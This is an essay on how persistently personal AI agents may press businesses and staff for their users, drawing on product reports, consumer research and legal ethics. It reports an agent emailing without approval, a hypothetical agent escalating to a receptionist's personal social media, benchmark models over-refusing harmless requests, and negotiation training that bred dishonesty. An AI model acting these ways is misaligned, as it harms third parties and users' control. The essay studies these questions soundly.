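# How hard a personal AI agent may press other people on its user's behalf

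## What personal agents do to people who are not their users

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person over time, using that person's accounts, email or phone line. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more broadly, as anything that can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal. Its example is the request "get me a better mobile phone contract", which an assistant would carry out by comparing offers, choosing one, authorising the switch, cancelling the old contract and arranging payment of the cancellation fees. The paper placed such assistants in the near future, and by December 2026 several companies offered agents that run errands roughly like this.

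Many of these errands involve another person, who did not choose the agent but reads its email, answers its call or decides on its request. People have long asked how far a lawyer or negotiator may go for a client. The same question applies to personal agents that handle refunds and cable bills, for which few people ever had a representative.

An agent's user is the person it acts for (called the "principal" in law and many papers), and its provider is the company that builds or runs it. A third party is anyone else the agent contacts or affects. The counterparty is the third party who can grant or refuse what the agent asks for. If an agent phones a shop to ask for a refund and the clerk who answers has no power to issue one, the clerk is a third party and the shop is the counterparty.

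Advocacy means seeking a result for the user through true information, argument, offers and proper complaint channels. Extraction means getting a concession by burdening, frightening or deceiving someone, rather than through reasons, a fair offer or a valid claim. Persistence can serve either. A second email may reach someone who overlooked the first, but a tenth may work only by attrition, which means repeating a request until the other side finds it easier to give in than to refuse again.

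### What the products can do

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that fills in forms, negotiates, lowers bills and keeps working after the user closes the app. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) reported that Meta opened phone calls to all paying subscribers in November. The calls reach US businesses only, and subscriptions start at $20 a month, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta’s Muse can now handle your phone call chores for you*. The number of calls could be large. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites an estimate of more than 10 million downloads of the Muse app in little over a month, though free users cannot place calls.

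Elon Musk announced a calling feature for Grok Bot, an agent from his company SpaceX, on October 25, and by November 3 all of its users could apparently have it phone US businesses. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) describes a call the bot made to the cable company Comcast for Peter Yang, who makes online videos. The bot worked through the phone menu, turned down three upsells and used a competitor's cheaper offer as leverage. It cut his bill from $84 to $45 a month in about 25 minutes, and paused for his approval before accepting the final terms. Another user recovered a $100 gift card from Verizon after 51 minutes. Pleased users chose to post these calls, so they show what the agent can do but very little about how often it succeeds. Teslarati also mentions a representative who refused to cancel a subscription once it was clear the caller was an AI.

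On December 4, Grok Bot gained the ability to call from the user's own phone number, according to ETV Bharat's *Grok Bot Receives New Features* (2026). A business receiving such a call would presumably see a customer's number and nothing on the screen showing that the caller is software.

Google has had calling features for longer, among them Call For Me on its Pixel phones. Instinct, an assistant from the San Francisco start-up Spear Street Technology, has a calling service named Concierge. According to ENTER.CO's *Instinct por WhatsApp, así funciona el asistente personal*, the published examples include phoning a company about a problem with a cable bill and getting onto a dentist's cancellation list. Instinct also has its own email address, and a user who wants to return a purchase can forward the order confirmation to have the agent deal with the shop's support staff until it obtains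 the return label. In late November the service was still free and open by invitation only, according to OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. Sierra, where Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, previously worked, makes customer-service agents for businesses, so the party answering a call is not always a person either.

OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, in September and extended them to its $20-a-month plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks before its price fell by $300. The dot notices the drop, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because the agent finds the claim itself, a store that receives such requests will hear from customers who would never have noticed they could make one.

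### Disclosure, limits and approval

Cursor, a coding service that includes the Grok Bot agent in some of its plans, sets rules for the agent's phone calls in its *Grok Bot Terms*. Each call includes a notice that a virtual assistant is calling on the user's behalf, and users may not disable it. The terms prohibit marketing, mass calls, impersonation and harassment, but do not specify how many repeated calls count as harassment. The provider may honour opt-out requests, block numbers and end calls at its sole discretion, so a business that asks for the calls to stop has no guarantee that they will.

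Those terms also make the user the "caller of record", solely responsible for every call, and allow calls only to people who have agreed to hear from the user. A call about a disputed bill seems not to meet that last condition, unless a business agrees to such calls by publishing its phone number. Cursor does not make clear whether it does. Cursor also asks users to apply "appropriate human review" before they permit actions with material effects on third parties, so the person who stands to gain is the one who judges those effects.

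Meta has published less. In its launch statement, it explains when Muse asks the user for approval but makes no promise about what Muse will tell the people it calls. Matt Schlicht, a Meta employee, posted a recreation of a call in which Muse phoned a Volvo dealership for him and waited 15 minutes on hold. Engadget observed that Muse told the dealership it was calling on Schlicht's behalf and transcribing the call, but did not explicitly identify itself as an AI. One recreated call is not enough to establish what Muse usually does. Another employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that Muse was an AI, so at least some recipients learn or guess what they are talking to.

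That complaint appears in *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times about Meta's attempt to have people make the calls instead. Shortly after the launch, Meta gave half of its employees a version of Muse that could hand a call to a human contractor. A vice-president wrote in an internal post that some tests with human callers had success rates of 95 to 98 per cent, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. She also conceded that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss", and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. Meta told Reuters that it would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures".

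The gap in success rates is consistent with recipients turning machines away, but it is impossible to say how much of the gap this explains without Meta's figure for AI calls or its definition of success. Using human callers did not guarantee decent treatment. An employee who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call.

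The companies have disclosed little about how many calls their agents can make. da Costa, in *Muse Now Lets AI Make Phone Calls to U.S. Businesses*, found that Meta had not specified how many calls each plan includes or published all of its call-handling policies. An OpenAI employee told Engadget, for *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, that daily caps on some kinds of work differ between plans, but did not give the figures. Bland's *meta muse*, the documentation for a phone service that users can connect to Muse, lists limits of one call at a time, 60 minutes per outgoing call and 100 texts a day. As stated, the text limit applies to a user's daily total, so it would not by itself prevent many texts to the same recipient.

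Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but Instinct does not always wait for final approval. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) records a complaint by the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton that in August Instinct sent an email from her account without checking with her first. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected the agent from her inbox, and Spear Street Technology later said it had made changes to prevent some actions. An approval step protects the user from the agent, but it protects the recipient only to the extent that the user considers the recipient before approving.

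### From one instruction to a chain of contacts

In a hypothetical case, a woman cancels her gym membership and the gym keeps $60 of her money. In version A, her contract requires the gym to refund it. In version B, the contract lets the gym keep it, and she is asking for a refund as goodwill. In both versions, she types only "get my money back" to her agent. A capable agent might then proceed as follows.

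1. It turns the sentence into a result it can check, namely $60 back on her card. Her instruction sets no limit on time, attempts or methods.
2. It searches her email and accounts for the contract, the cancellation notice and the charge. At this point it could find out whether it is in version A or version B.
3. It decides whom to contact, through which channel, and what to tell them about her. Tom's Guide describes Muse doing this on its own before a call: the agent identifies the business, finds the number and chooses which details to pass on.
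4. It drafts an email to the gym and, if the product works as Meta describes, asks her to approve it.
5. Hearing nothing, it follows up some days later. Then it phones the front desk, gets through any menu, waits on hold and speaks to the receptionist, who says there is no refund.
6. It makes a new plan and asks for a manager. A move from a request to a stronger step is an escalation.
7. The manager also refuses. The agent now considers a complaint to a regulator, a bad public review, and a message to the receptionist's personal social media account, which it has found online.

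The receptionist did not write the gym's refund policy and cannot issue refunds. She is a third party to the dispute, and the gym is the counterparty.

How much of this the user sees depends on the product and on her curiosity. She approves the first email and later reads a summary. The agent can search her records, choose what to reveal about her and change its plan after a refusal, all without messaging her. On Grok Bot, a "chief of staff" bot can manage several specialist bots that write to each other directly, according to Business Today's *xAI Launches Grok Bot*. She could look into most of it if she wished. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, Grok Bot shows a live transcript during calls, and OpenAI has added a view of what a dot is working on. But a log of the agent's actions will not show that three members were waiting at the desk while the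 receptionist was on the phone.

Providers also have a reason to make their agents ask her less often. Gabriel and colleagues write that an assistant that checks too much loses the convenience people expect of it, though checking too little leads to serious mistakes. OpenAI now says a dot is less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, but still checks before important actions. Whoever designs the product decides whether a third follow-up to the gym counts as important or falls under her approval of the first email.

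### How an agent differs from a human representative

A friend or a paid assistant could take every step in the gym case. The most obvious difference with an agent is that another attempt costs the user much less. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a call to the gym takes the user 20 minutes and that she values her time at $25 an hour. Each call then costs her about $8.30, so another is worth making only if it has a better than 14 per cent chance of recovering the $60. If her agent makes the same call for 20 cents' worth of her subscription, one chance in 300 is enough. The handling cost, meaning the time, money and strain that one contact imposes on whoever receives it, does not fall in the same way, because a 20-minute call takes up 20 minutes of the receptionist's shift whoever places it.

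An agent's attempt to press someone costs the user little, but it costs the provider more. When Grok Bot users began to hit their weekly limits early, Musk wrote that the cost of serving the agent had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue", Teslarati reported. Such limits exist to save computing power, and they restrain an agent's persistence only as a side effect. As computing gets cheaper, a provider can relax them without considering whether the people the agent contacts have had enough.

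A user with a team of bots can also pursue a gym, an airline and a landlord in the same hour. Schlicht wrote that he has Muse make several calls like the Volvo one every day. The effect is larger across users, because one model may act for thousands of former members of the same gym chain and try the same approach with every branch.

Embarrassment also restrains people. Someone who has phoned twice about $60 tends to feel awkward about calling a third time, and a human assistant who must deal with the same front desk next month has a reputation to protect. Much ordinary restraint probably comes from such feelings rather than from any principle about refunds. Embarrassment does not stop an agent. An agent stops when its training leads it to, when the product cuts it off, or when it has a stopping rule, which tells it when to end its attempts or go back to the user. The woman in the gym case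 did not give her agent a stopping rule.

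## The case for a tireless advocate

The woman in the gym case gave her agent no stopping rule, and some people would count that as an advantage. In version A, where her contract requires a refund, the gym already holds her $60 and can keep it without ever refusing her if she gives up after an unanswered email and a long wait on hold. An agent that doesn't give up prevents this and, on this view, only gets her what the contract promised.

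### How firms gain when people give up

Friction is the effort a procedure requires of people before they get what they ask for, whether or not anyone intended it. Chad Maisel and the Stanford economist Neale Mahoney give an example in *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative. An airline cancelled a flight that one of them had booked and promised an automatic refund, which did not arrive. The estimated phone wait was more than two hours, and the next day an automated agent hung up. In a chat session, the airline promised the refund again, but it came only after another 22 minutes of chat some days later. Getting the refund took about an hour of effort, even though the airline never disputed the claim.

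Some friction is deliberate. According to Maisel and Mahoney, until federal regulators intervened in 2023, the car lender Toyota Motor Credit had its phone staff keep promoting products until a customer had asked to cancel three times. Staff then told the customer to send the request in writing. Customers who gave up after the second request never learned that they had to write. Maisel and Mahoney also cite a study, which Mahoney co-wrote, finding that making cancellation harder can raise a company's revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the product.

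They estimate that such hassles cost American families at least $165 billion a year. Using a federal time-use survey, they multiplied the approximate time people spend on each activity by average hourly earnings, then added outside figures for fees and spam. Groundwork Collaborative's *ICYMI*, a summary of the findings, attributes $90 billion to junk fees, $41 billion to health care hassles and more than $32 billion to spam and robocalls. Economists in the Biden White House, where both authors also worked, produced the $90 billion figure by analyzing ten kinds of fees.

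The total measures a burden, much of which is not money that anyone owes. No agent can get a refund for a spam call. A customer who asks a hotel to waive a fee she accepted at checkout is asking for a favour. An hour on hold is also not necessarily worth an hour's wages to the person waiting. The estimate is reasonable evidence that friction is costly, but it doesn't measure how much a persistent agent would recover.

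Mahoney thinks agents could recover a good deal of money. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, he argues that they reduce the friction that companies rely on to keep forgotten fees and payments. He says agents are "like a superpower for consumers" and that this gives companies a reason to block them. The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* uses the term "inattention profits" for what firms earn from customers who forget to cancel a renewal or never ask for a better rate. It also warns that the savings may not last, since firms can raise prices for everyone or give slower service to customers who send agents.

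### Denied insurance claims

The numbers are firmer for US health insurance, because some insurers must report how many denials people appeal and how many of those denials are upheld. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. KFF found that insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19 per cent of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, roughly one in 320. Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials, so about a third of appeals succeeded.

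Patients whose insurer rejects their appeal can sometimes take the case to an independent reviewer. They did so at least 5,881 times, which KFF puts at 4 per cent of rejected appeals. The rate is probably low partly because patients don't know they have this option. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a right to outside review, and 51 per cent were unsure.

People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case or a large bill, so we can't conclude that a third of all denials are wrong. But so many denials are never appealed that even a low error rate among them would matter. If appeals against those denials succeeded only a tenth as often, nearly 3 million more claims would be paid.

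AHIP, the insurers' trade group, blamed most denials on incorrect, incomplete or duplicate submissions and on treatments that plans do not cover, in a statement carried by Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. KFF's figures partly support this. Of the reasons insurers recorded, 25 per cent were administrative faults, 13 per cent were excluded services and only 5 per cent were lack of medical necessity. Another 36 per cent were listed as "other", which leaves the actual reason unknown.

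If AHIP is right, an agent could still do a lot of good by finding the missing form and sending it in, which takes diligence and some knowledge of the rules but puts no pressure on anybody. The insurance figures are strong evidence for agents that don't abandon a claim, but weaker evidence for agents that keep pushing after someone has considered the claim and refused it.

### Persistence for people who have little of it

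A few customers already behave like tireless agents. They complain, ask for the manager, post angry reviews and sue. In *Theory of the Nudnik*, Arbel and Shapira (2020) call them nudniks, from a Yiddish word for a nag, and argue that they help other customers. A public complaint warns people away from a bad seller and can reveal faults that managers had missed, so the seller has a reason to treat everyone better.

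Furth-Matzkin (2021), in *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism*, accepts much of this, but the surveys she reviews suggest that people who complain tend to be younger, better educated and better paid than those who stay quiet. Sellers can increasingly predict which customers will complain and can placate them with special treatment, so the benefits of complaining go mostly to people who were already doing well.

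Agents might correct some of that. A night-shift worker who has no free time during the day and dislikes arguing could use one to pursue a claim as persistently as a practised complainer. And once any customer might press a claim, a seller gains less from identifying those who complain most and paying only them. This seems to me the most attractive part of the case, but it depends on who has agents and what the agents do with a grievance. Other customers learn nothing about the seller from a refund agreed in a private chat.

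### Agents that answer to their users

None of this helps if the agent is not on the user's side. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that by default it won't be. They distinguish a platform agent, which a large technology company controls for its own benefit, from an agent advocate, which acts exclusively for its user. Unlike a lawyer representing one client, today's platforms stand between two parties and take value from both. Kapoor et al. think platform agents will come first because the big companies already have the users, the data and the money invested. Such agents could watch people more closely, steer their purchases and make it hard to leave.

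To get agent advocates instead, they call for open AI models and publicly funded computing power, so that small companies can build agents without depending on a platform. They also want shared technical standards and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting agents out. Ideally, the agent would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

Muse and OpenAI's dots seem closer to the platform end. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so a user might wonder whether Muse would pursue a refund from a major advertiser as persistently as one from a local gym, though this is only a suspicion. Lindsay Owens, who runs Groundwork Collaborative, raised a related concern with CBS News, that companies could steer users towards products on which they earn a commission.

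*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), proposes that companies that develop and deploy agents should owe users a legal duty of loyalty, much like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. They would need the user's express consent for certain high-stakes actions. The duty would cover only the task the user had delegated, and would apply first in sectors such as health care and finance.

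Loyalty in this sense stops a provider from betraying its user, but it doesn't determine how many times an agent may ring the gym. The Stanford paper does propose one protection for the counterparty, which should be able to check who the user is, who controls the agent and what the user has authorised, so that it can refuse anything the user hasn't authorised. This would do little for the gym, because a tenth phone call still falls within the instruction "get my money back".

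### Testing whether agents stay loyal

An agent can also let its user down by being too agreeable. Developers train AI models to help whoever is talking to them, and on a phone call that person may be the company's retention specialist. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, built a test called PrincipalBench to measure how well models resist this tendency. In each of its 75 scenarios, a user briefs the agent, which then talks over several turns with a counterparty played by another AI model. In one scenario, the user is asking $15,000 for a car, will accept as little as $12,000, and wants the agent to keep that minimum secret. The buyer opens by asking the agent for the lowest price the user will accept.

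Li and Shi sort the possible failures into six kinds.

| Kind of failure | What the agent does wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact the user wanted kept private | Tells the buyer the $12,000 minimum |
| Capitulation | Abandons the user's position under pressure | Accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave |
| Posture | Weakens the user's position with a hint | Lets slip that the seller is eager |
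| Authoring | Puts the secret or concession into a document | Writes an advert that gives the lowest price |
| Moderation | Exposes a confidence that belongs to someone else | Identifies a witness in a workplace investigation |
| Sanity | Refuses a harmless request | Will not share the user's sourdough recipe with a colleague |

The sanity scenarios are there because an agent that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

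The main comparison covered 13 models on 36 of the scenarios, with three versions of the instructions and five repetitions. AI judges marked a conversation as harmful if the agent had failed in any of several ways. Nine models had harm rates of 20 per cent or less. The other four were GLM-4.6 at 46 per cent, GPT-5-mini at 53.6, GPT-5 at 71.1 and Qwen3.5-27B at 75.3. The judges flagged the last three for declining legitimate requests in 67 per cent of conversations and for leaking secrets in only 3 per cent.

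Li and Shi also wrote loyalty rules instructing the model to treat the other party as "an adversarial stranger" whose claims it cannot verify. In a single run, the rules cut harm from 25 to 12 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but they tended to make the three worst models refuse even more. No method they tried produced an agent that both leaked little and refused little.

"Harm" in these results means failing the user, so an agent can score well while treating the counterparty poorly. The car seller's instructions tell the agent not to mention that it is an AI, so an agent that hides this from the buyer is following instructions. In another scenario, a conference rejects a paper partly over suspected plagiarism, and its author asks whether anyone had raised concerns about originality. The agent fails if it tells him. There may be good reasons for such secrecy, but the score doesn't account for his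 interest in knowing. The judges looked for fabrication and deception, but the published results report both only as part of the overall harm rate, so readers can't tell whether the most loyal agents were also honest.

It may be hard to train an agent to be both honest and good at negotiating. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

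Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles bills and complaints by phone, so the company clearly has an interest in having agents judged mainly by their loyalty to the user. The tests also show only whether the agent gives way under pressure from the other side, and they reveal very little about how hard it would push a receptionist who had said no.

### When the claim is not valid

Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, gave Muse access to his inbox, and it noticed that some dress shirts he had bought for about $70 were now on sale. He asked the store to match the lower price, and it refused. Muse then suggested wording for a one-time "courtesy exception". Lindsey sent the request, and the store refunded $54.11, according to NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Persistence won a concession the store had just refused, and much of what agents win is of this kind. In The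 Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, the writer's Muse offers to call his internet provider's retention team to get his bill lowered, though nothing suggests the provider had overcharged him.

I see nothing wrong with what Lindsey did. He made one more polite request, and the store could have refused again. But an instruction like "get my money back" produces the same effort in both versions of the gym case, even though the contract in version B lets the gym keep the $60.

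Arbel and Shapira answer a similar worry about human nudniks. As Furth-Matzkin summarises it, they concede that some complaints are frivolous but hold that most are made in good faith, and they point to studies in which people complain more when quality is low. But the people in those studies had to make the effort to complain themselves, which may have discouraged some frivolous complaints.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 former gym members have a valid claim and 100 do not. Those with valid claims are angrier, so 30 of them call a third time, compared with 5 of the others. If the manager pays every third-time caller, 30 of the 35 claims she pays are valid. If all 200 send agents that always call a third time, only half are. She must then examine each claim or stop paying third-time callers, and if she stops, members with valid claims lose along with the rest.

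A better reply is that an agent can tell the two versions apart. It can read the contract in seconds, which most people never do, and press on only if the gym owes the money. In version B it could ask once, say that it is asking for goodwill, and accept the answer. Most of the case for a tireless advocate survives, because the argument from friction was about money that firms owe. But how long the agent persists must then depend on the merits of the claim, and a provider would have to build that in.

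### When the counterparty is small

Groundwork's examples involve companies such as airlines, insurers and banks, but agents also deal with much smaller sellers. Megan Roszak, a business founder in San Francisco, told CBS News that she used to skip returns to Poshmark and Etsy because they were a nuisance, and that her agent had now got $250 back. On both sites, the seller may be a tiny shop or someone clearing out a wardrobe. An individual seller has no phone menu or retention script and reads every message herself.

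Defenders can fairly answer that a small seller owes a refund as much as a large company does. If the coat arrived torn, the buyer should get her money back, and her agent may say so and use the marketplace's complaints procedure. But the defenders' reason for wearing the other side down no longer applies, because the agent's persistence was supposed to match the obstacles a company had put in the way, and this seller has put up none.

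Kapoor and colleagues suggest another answer, giving each party its own agent. The seller could then let her agent deal with the buyer's, with almost no effort of her own. That could work well once both sides have agents of similar quality. Until then, strangers would have to adopt agents just to cope with other people's. Two tireless agents might also never reach a settlement unless someone else can decide between them. Kapoor and colleagues foresee part of this problem and propose that agents transact through clearinghouses, independent services that would offer recourse for misconduct and watch for harm to outsiders. They also concede that agent advocates would not prevent malicious uses such as harassment, and might embolden the people behind them.

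## The case for an advocate with duties to the other side

The Stanford proposal for a duty of loyalty takes lawyers as its model, but lawyers also owe duties to people who are not their clients, and they have argued for two centuries about how far those duties go. Their experience suggests that in the gym case, the agent works for the woman alone and should try hard to get her $60, but that there are things it may not do to the receptionist or the gym.

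### Loyalty without limits, and its critics

Henry Brougham gave the classic statement of an advocate's unlimited loyalty in 1820, when he defended Queen Caroline before the House of Lords. Her husband, King George IV, wanted to be rid of her, and his government had introduced a bill to dissolve the marriage and take away her title. Brougham told the Lords that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world, and that person is his client", and must save that client whatever suffering this brings on others. He knew that George had once secretly married a Catholic, which could have cost him the throne, and he later described the passage as a threat aimed mainly at the king.

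Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, made a gentler case in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). He asked whether a lawyer who obeys every professional rule leads a life worthy of moral respect, since he devotes his skill to one client when other people may need or deserve it more. Fried answered that we don't think worse of people for favouring their friends. "[J]ustice is not all", he wrote (quoted in Kennedy's 2025 tribute to him), and people may give part of their concern to whomever they like. He called a lawyer a "special purpose friend", who adopts the client's interests as his own in legal matters.

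Fried's lawyer, who acts as his client's friend, still has limits. He may use an unjust rule for his client, such as a time limit that lets a debtor avoid paying a genuine debt, because the legal system is then responsible for the injustice. He may not lie to people or humiliate them, because those are wrongs he commits himself. By that test, it is hard to justify an agent wearing down a receptionist, even though the theory is meant to defend loyalty.

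Critics also pointed out that clients pay for this friendship. Moorhead and Cahill-O'Callaghan studied the values of commercial lawyers, and their data suggest that the more zealous ones are motivated more by self-interest than by concern for clients. An AI agent earns no fee, but its provider will presumably sell more subscriptions if the agent is known for winning refunds.

Richard Wasserstrom objected in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975) that professional roles, including the lawyer's, often lead people to set aside moral considerations that would otherwise matter a great deal. His example is a client who wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. On the usual view, the lawyer drafts the will without asking whether it is fair to the children. Wasserstrom thought the state's power over a defendant might justify this attitude in criminal defence, but he doubted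 that it was justified in most other legal work.

David Luban challenged the usual justification in *The Adversary System Excuse*, an essay from the early 1980s. Lawyers who harm outsiders tend to reply that a contest between two partisans before a neutral judge serves truth or rights overall, so each lawyer can leave the other side to look after itself. Luban found little reason to think this system does better than the alternatives. He thought it worth keeping because it works tolerably and would be disruptive to replace, but he argued that so modest a justification cannot excuse a lawyer for treating someone in a way that would be wrong for anyone else. He too made an exception for criminal defence.

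A refund dispute has little in common with a criminal trial. A patient's dispute with a large insurer over a denied treatment is somewhat closer, because the patient has a lot to lose and the insurer is far more powerful. If Luban is right, her agent has a better excuse for aggressive tactics than the gym member's.

### Mere-zeal and hyper-zeal

Tim Dare (2004), in *Mere-Zeal, Hyper-Zeal and the Ethical Obligations of Lawyers*, argues that the debate had confused two kinds of effort. Mere-zeal means pursuing what the law entitles the client to, as vigorously as necessary. Hyper-zeal means pursuing whatever the client can get by legal means, whether or not she is entitled to it. Dare defends mere-zeal and rejects hyper-zeal. People who disagree about what is fair can live together because the law settles, well enough, what each of them may claim. A lawyer helps this arrangement work by securing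 what the client is entitled to, and can't use it to excuse getting her more.

In version A of the gym case, the contract entitles the woman to $60. Her agent may quote the clause, correct the receptionist, ask for the manager and complain to a regulator without going beyond mere-zeal. In version B, she has no entitlement. Her agent may ask once for a goodwill payment, but it becomes hyper-zealous if it keeps calling until the manager pays $60 to stop the calls. The agent in version A would also become hyper-zealous if it noticed that the gym was nervous and raised its demand to $200.

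Many real cases fall between the two versions. Suppose the contract promises a refund "unless the member has used the facilities that month", and she went in once that month to collect a towel. Neither the agent nor the manager can be sure who is right. Mere-zeal presumably allows the agent to press an arguable reading, as a lawyer would, as long as it doesn't present the reading as settled. Consumer law may also give her rights that the contract denies, so an agent that reads only the contract could give up too early in version B.

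The distinction fits bargaining less well. When Grok Bot got a customer's Comcast bill down to $45 a month, the customer had no right to that price, and Comcast had no right to keep him as a customer. One could say that he was entitled to leave, and therefore to tell Comcast that he might. That would allow the agent to mention a competitor's real offer but not invent one. But this stretches an idea about legal claims to cover ordinary haggling, which is a good part of what personal agents do.

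Dare's distinction also concerns what the advocate pursues more than how. An agent that phones the gym 40 times in a day over a valid $60 claim asks only for what the user is entitled to, so we need a rule about how the agent may pursue a claim in order to object to the calls.

### What lawyers may not do to third persons

The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, which every US state has adopted in some form, give Brougham little support. According to Verdict's *What It Means to Be a Zealous Advocate* (2024), only Massachusetts and the District of Columbia expressly require zeal. The Model Rules mention it only in the preamble and in a comment on Rule 1.3, neither of which is binding, and thirteen states have deleted these mentions. Under the same comment, a lawyer need not press for every advantage a client might gain, which is close to Dare's position.

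Three of the rules bear directly on how an advocate treats other people.

**Rule 3.1** bars a lawyer from bringing or defending a court proceeding, or arguing a point in one, without a basis in law and fact that is more than frivolous. A good-faith argument for changing the law is enough. The rule applies to court proceedings, so it would not cover an email to a gym, but an agent that followed its spirit would not present the request in version B as a legal right.

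**Rule 4.1** bars a lawyer from knowingly telling a third person something false about a material fact or the law. The legal commentary *III. Saber-rattling* notes that a lawyer breaks this rule by making the statement, whether or not anyone relies on it. An agent that told the receptionist the law gave her 24 hours to pay, when no such law existed, would fail this standard even if she ignored the claim. But the official comment on the rule allows some bluffing, because negotiators by convention don't treat a claim about the lowest price a client will accept as a statement of fact.

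Rule 4.4(a) limits pressure by barring lawyers from using means with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden a third person". *III. Saber-rattling* says the rule clearly covers threatening letters. The comment in North Dakota Courts' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons* gives the example of acting for a client only to harass or maliciously injure someone. But the same comment starts from the premise that a lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of other people's, and the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others* stresses that aggressive advocacy is still allowed if it is lawful.

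Whether Rule 4.4(a) would stop a tenth phone call depends on whether "purpose" means the client's overall aim or what the particular step contributes. If it means the overall aim, the call is allowed, because getting the user $60 is a substantial purpose. But nearly everything a lawyer does for a client serves some aim of the client's, so the rule would then prohibit only acts of spite. It is more useful to consider what each step contributes. A call to the manager may reach someone with the power to pay, but a tenth call that repeats what the same person heard in the ninth can help the user only by being a nuisance. Read this way, Rule 4.4(a) would be a fairly good test for attrition, though lawyers wrote it for other purposes and a disciplinary panel might read it differently.

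### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI companies have begun to write comparable rules for their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its general-access Claude models, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should merely take into account. A user belongs to both groups, but someone on the other end of a call belongs only to the second. If the receptionist says "please stop calling", Claude should treat this as information about what she wants, but it doesn't have to obey.

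Under the constitution, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Claude must meet a higher standard of honesty than lawyers, because Anthropic wants it basically never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, even with white lies. It may still withhold information. In the used-car sale from PrincipalBench, a lawyer could probably get away with falsely telling the buyer that the seller would never go below $14,000, while Claude would have to decline to give the minimum.

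Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It also holds Claude to a higher standard on harm when Claude chooses an action itself than when someone has asked for it. This matters a lot for personal agents because users give short instructions. The woman typed "get my money back" and never asked the agent to message the receptionist's personal social media account. If Claude did that, it would be acting on its own judgement, so the higher standard would apply.

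Anthropic is less specific about pressure. It names false urgency and threats as forms of manipulation, but in a list of protections for users. A receptionist is covered by more general language saying that Claude should influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. Anthropic also asks Claude to take care when it helps with things that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties. Wearing someone down over $60 seems to fit that description, but "take care" is vague. The passages on helpfulness, honesty and harm set no limit on repeated contact.

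Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, is stricter on a few points. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that the version in force since 12 November 2026 bans fake reviews and bots posing as humans, in a section on deceptive operations. A user whose agent threatened the gym with a truthful bad review would not obviously violate the policy.

### What OpenAI asks of GPT

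The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), listed among its goals preventing "serious harm to users or others", a threshold that a run of tiresome phone calls would rarely reach. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised it around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Care could cover a busy receptionist, since most people would recognise a norm against ringing a front desk all afternoon.

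One of OpenAI's examples, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, is close to the gym case. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee waived by any means, and customer service explains that only bereaved travellers qualify for an exception. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must tell the user that it failed and ask whether they are willing to pay. In Dare's terms, the user isn't entitled to the waiver, and "by any means" doesn't permit the model to lie for it.

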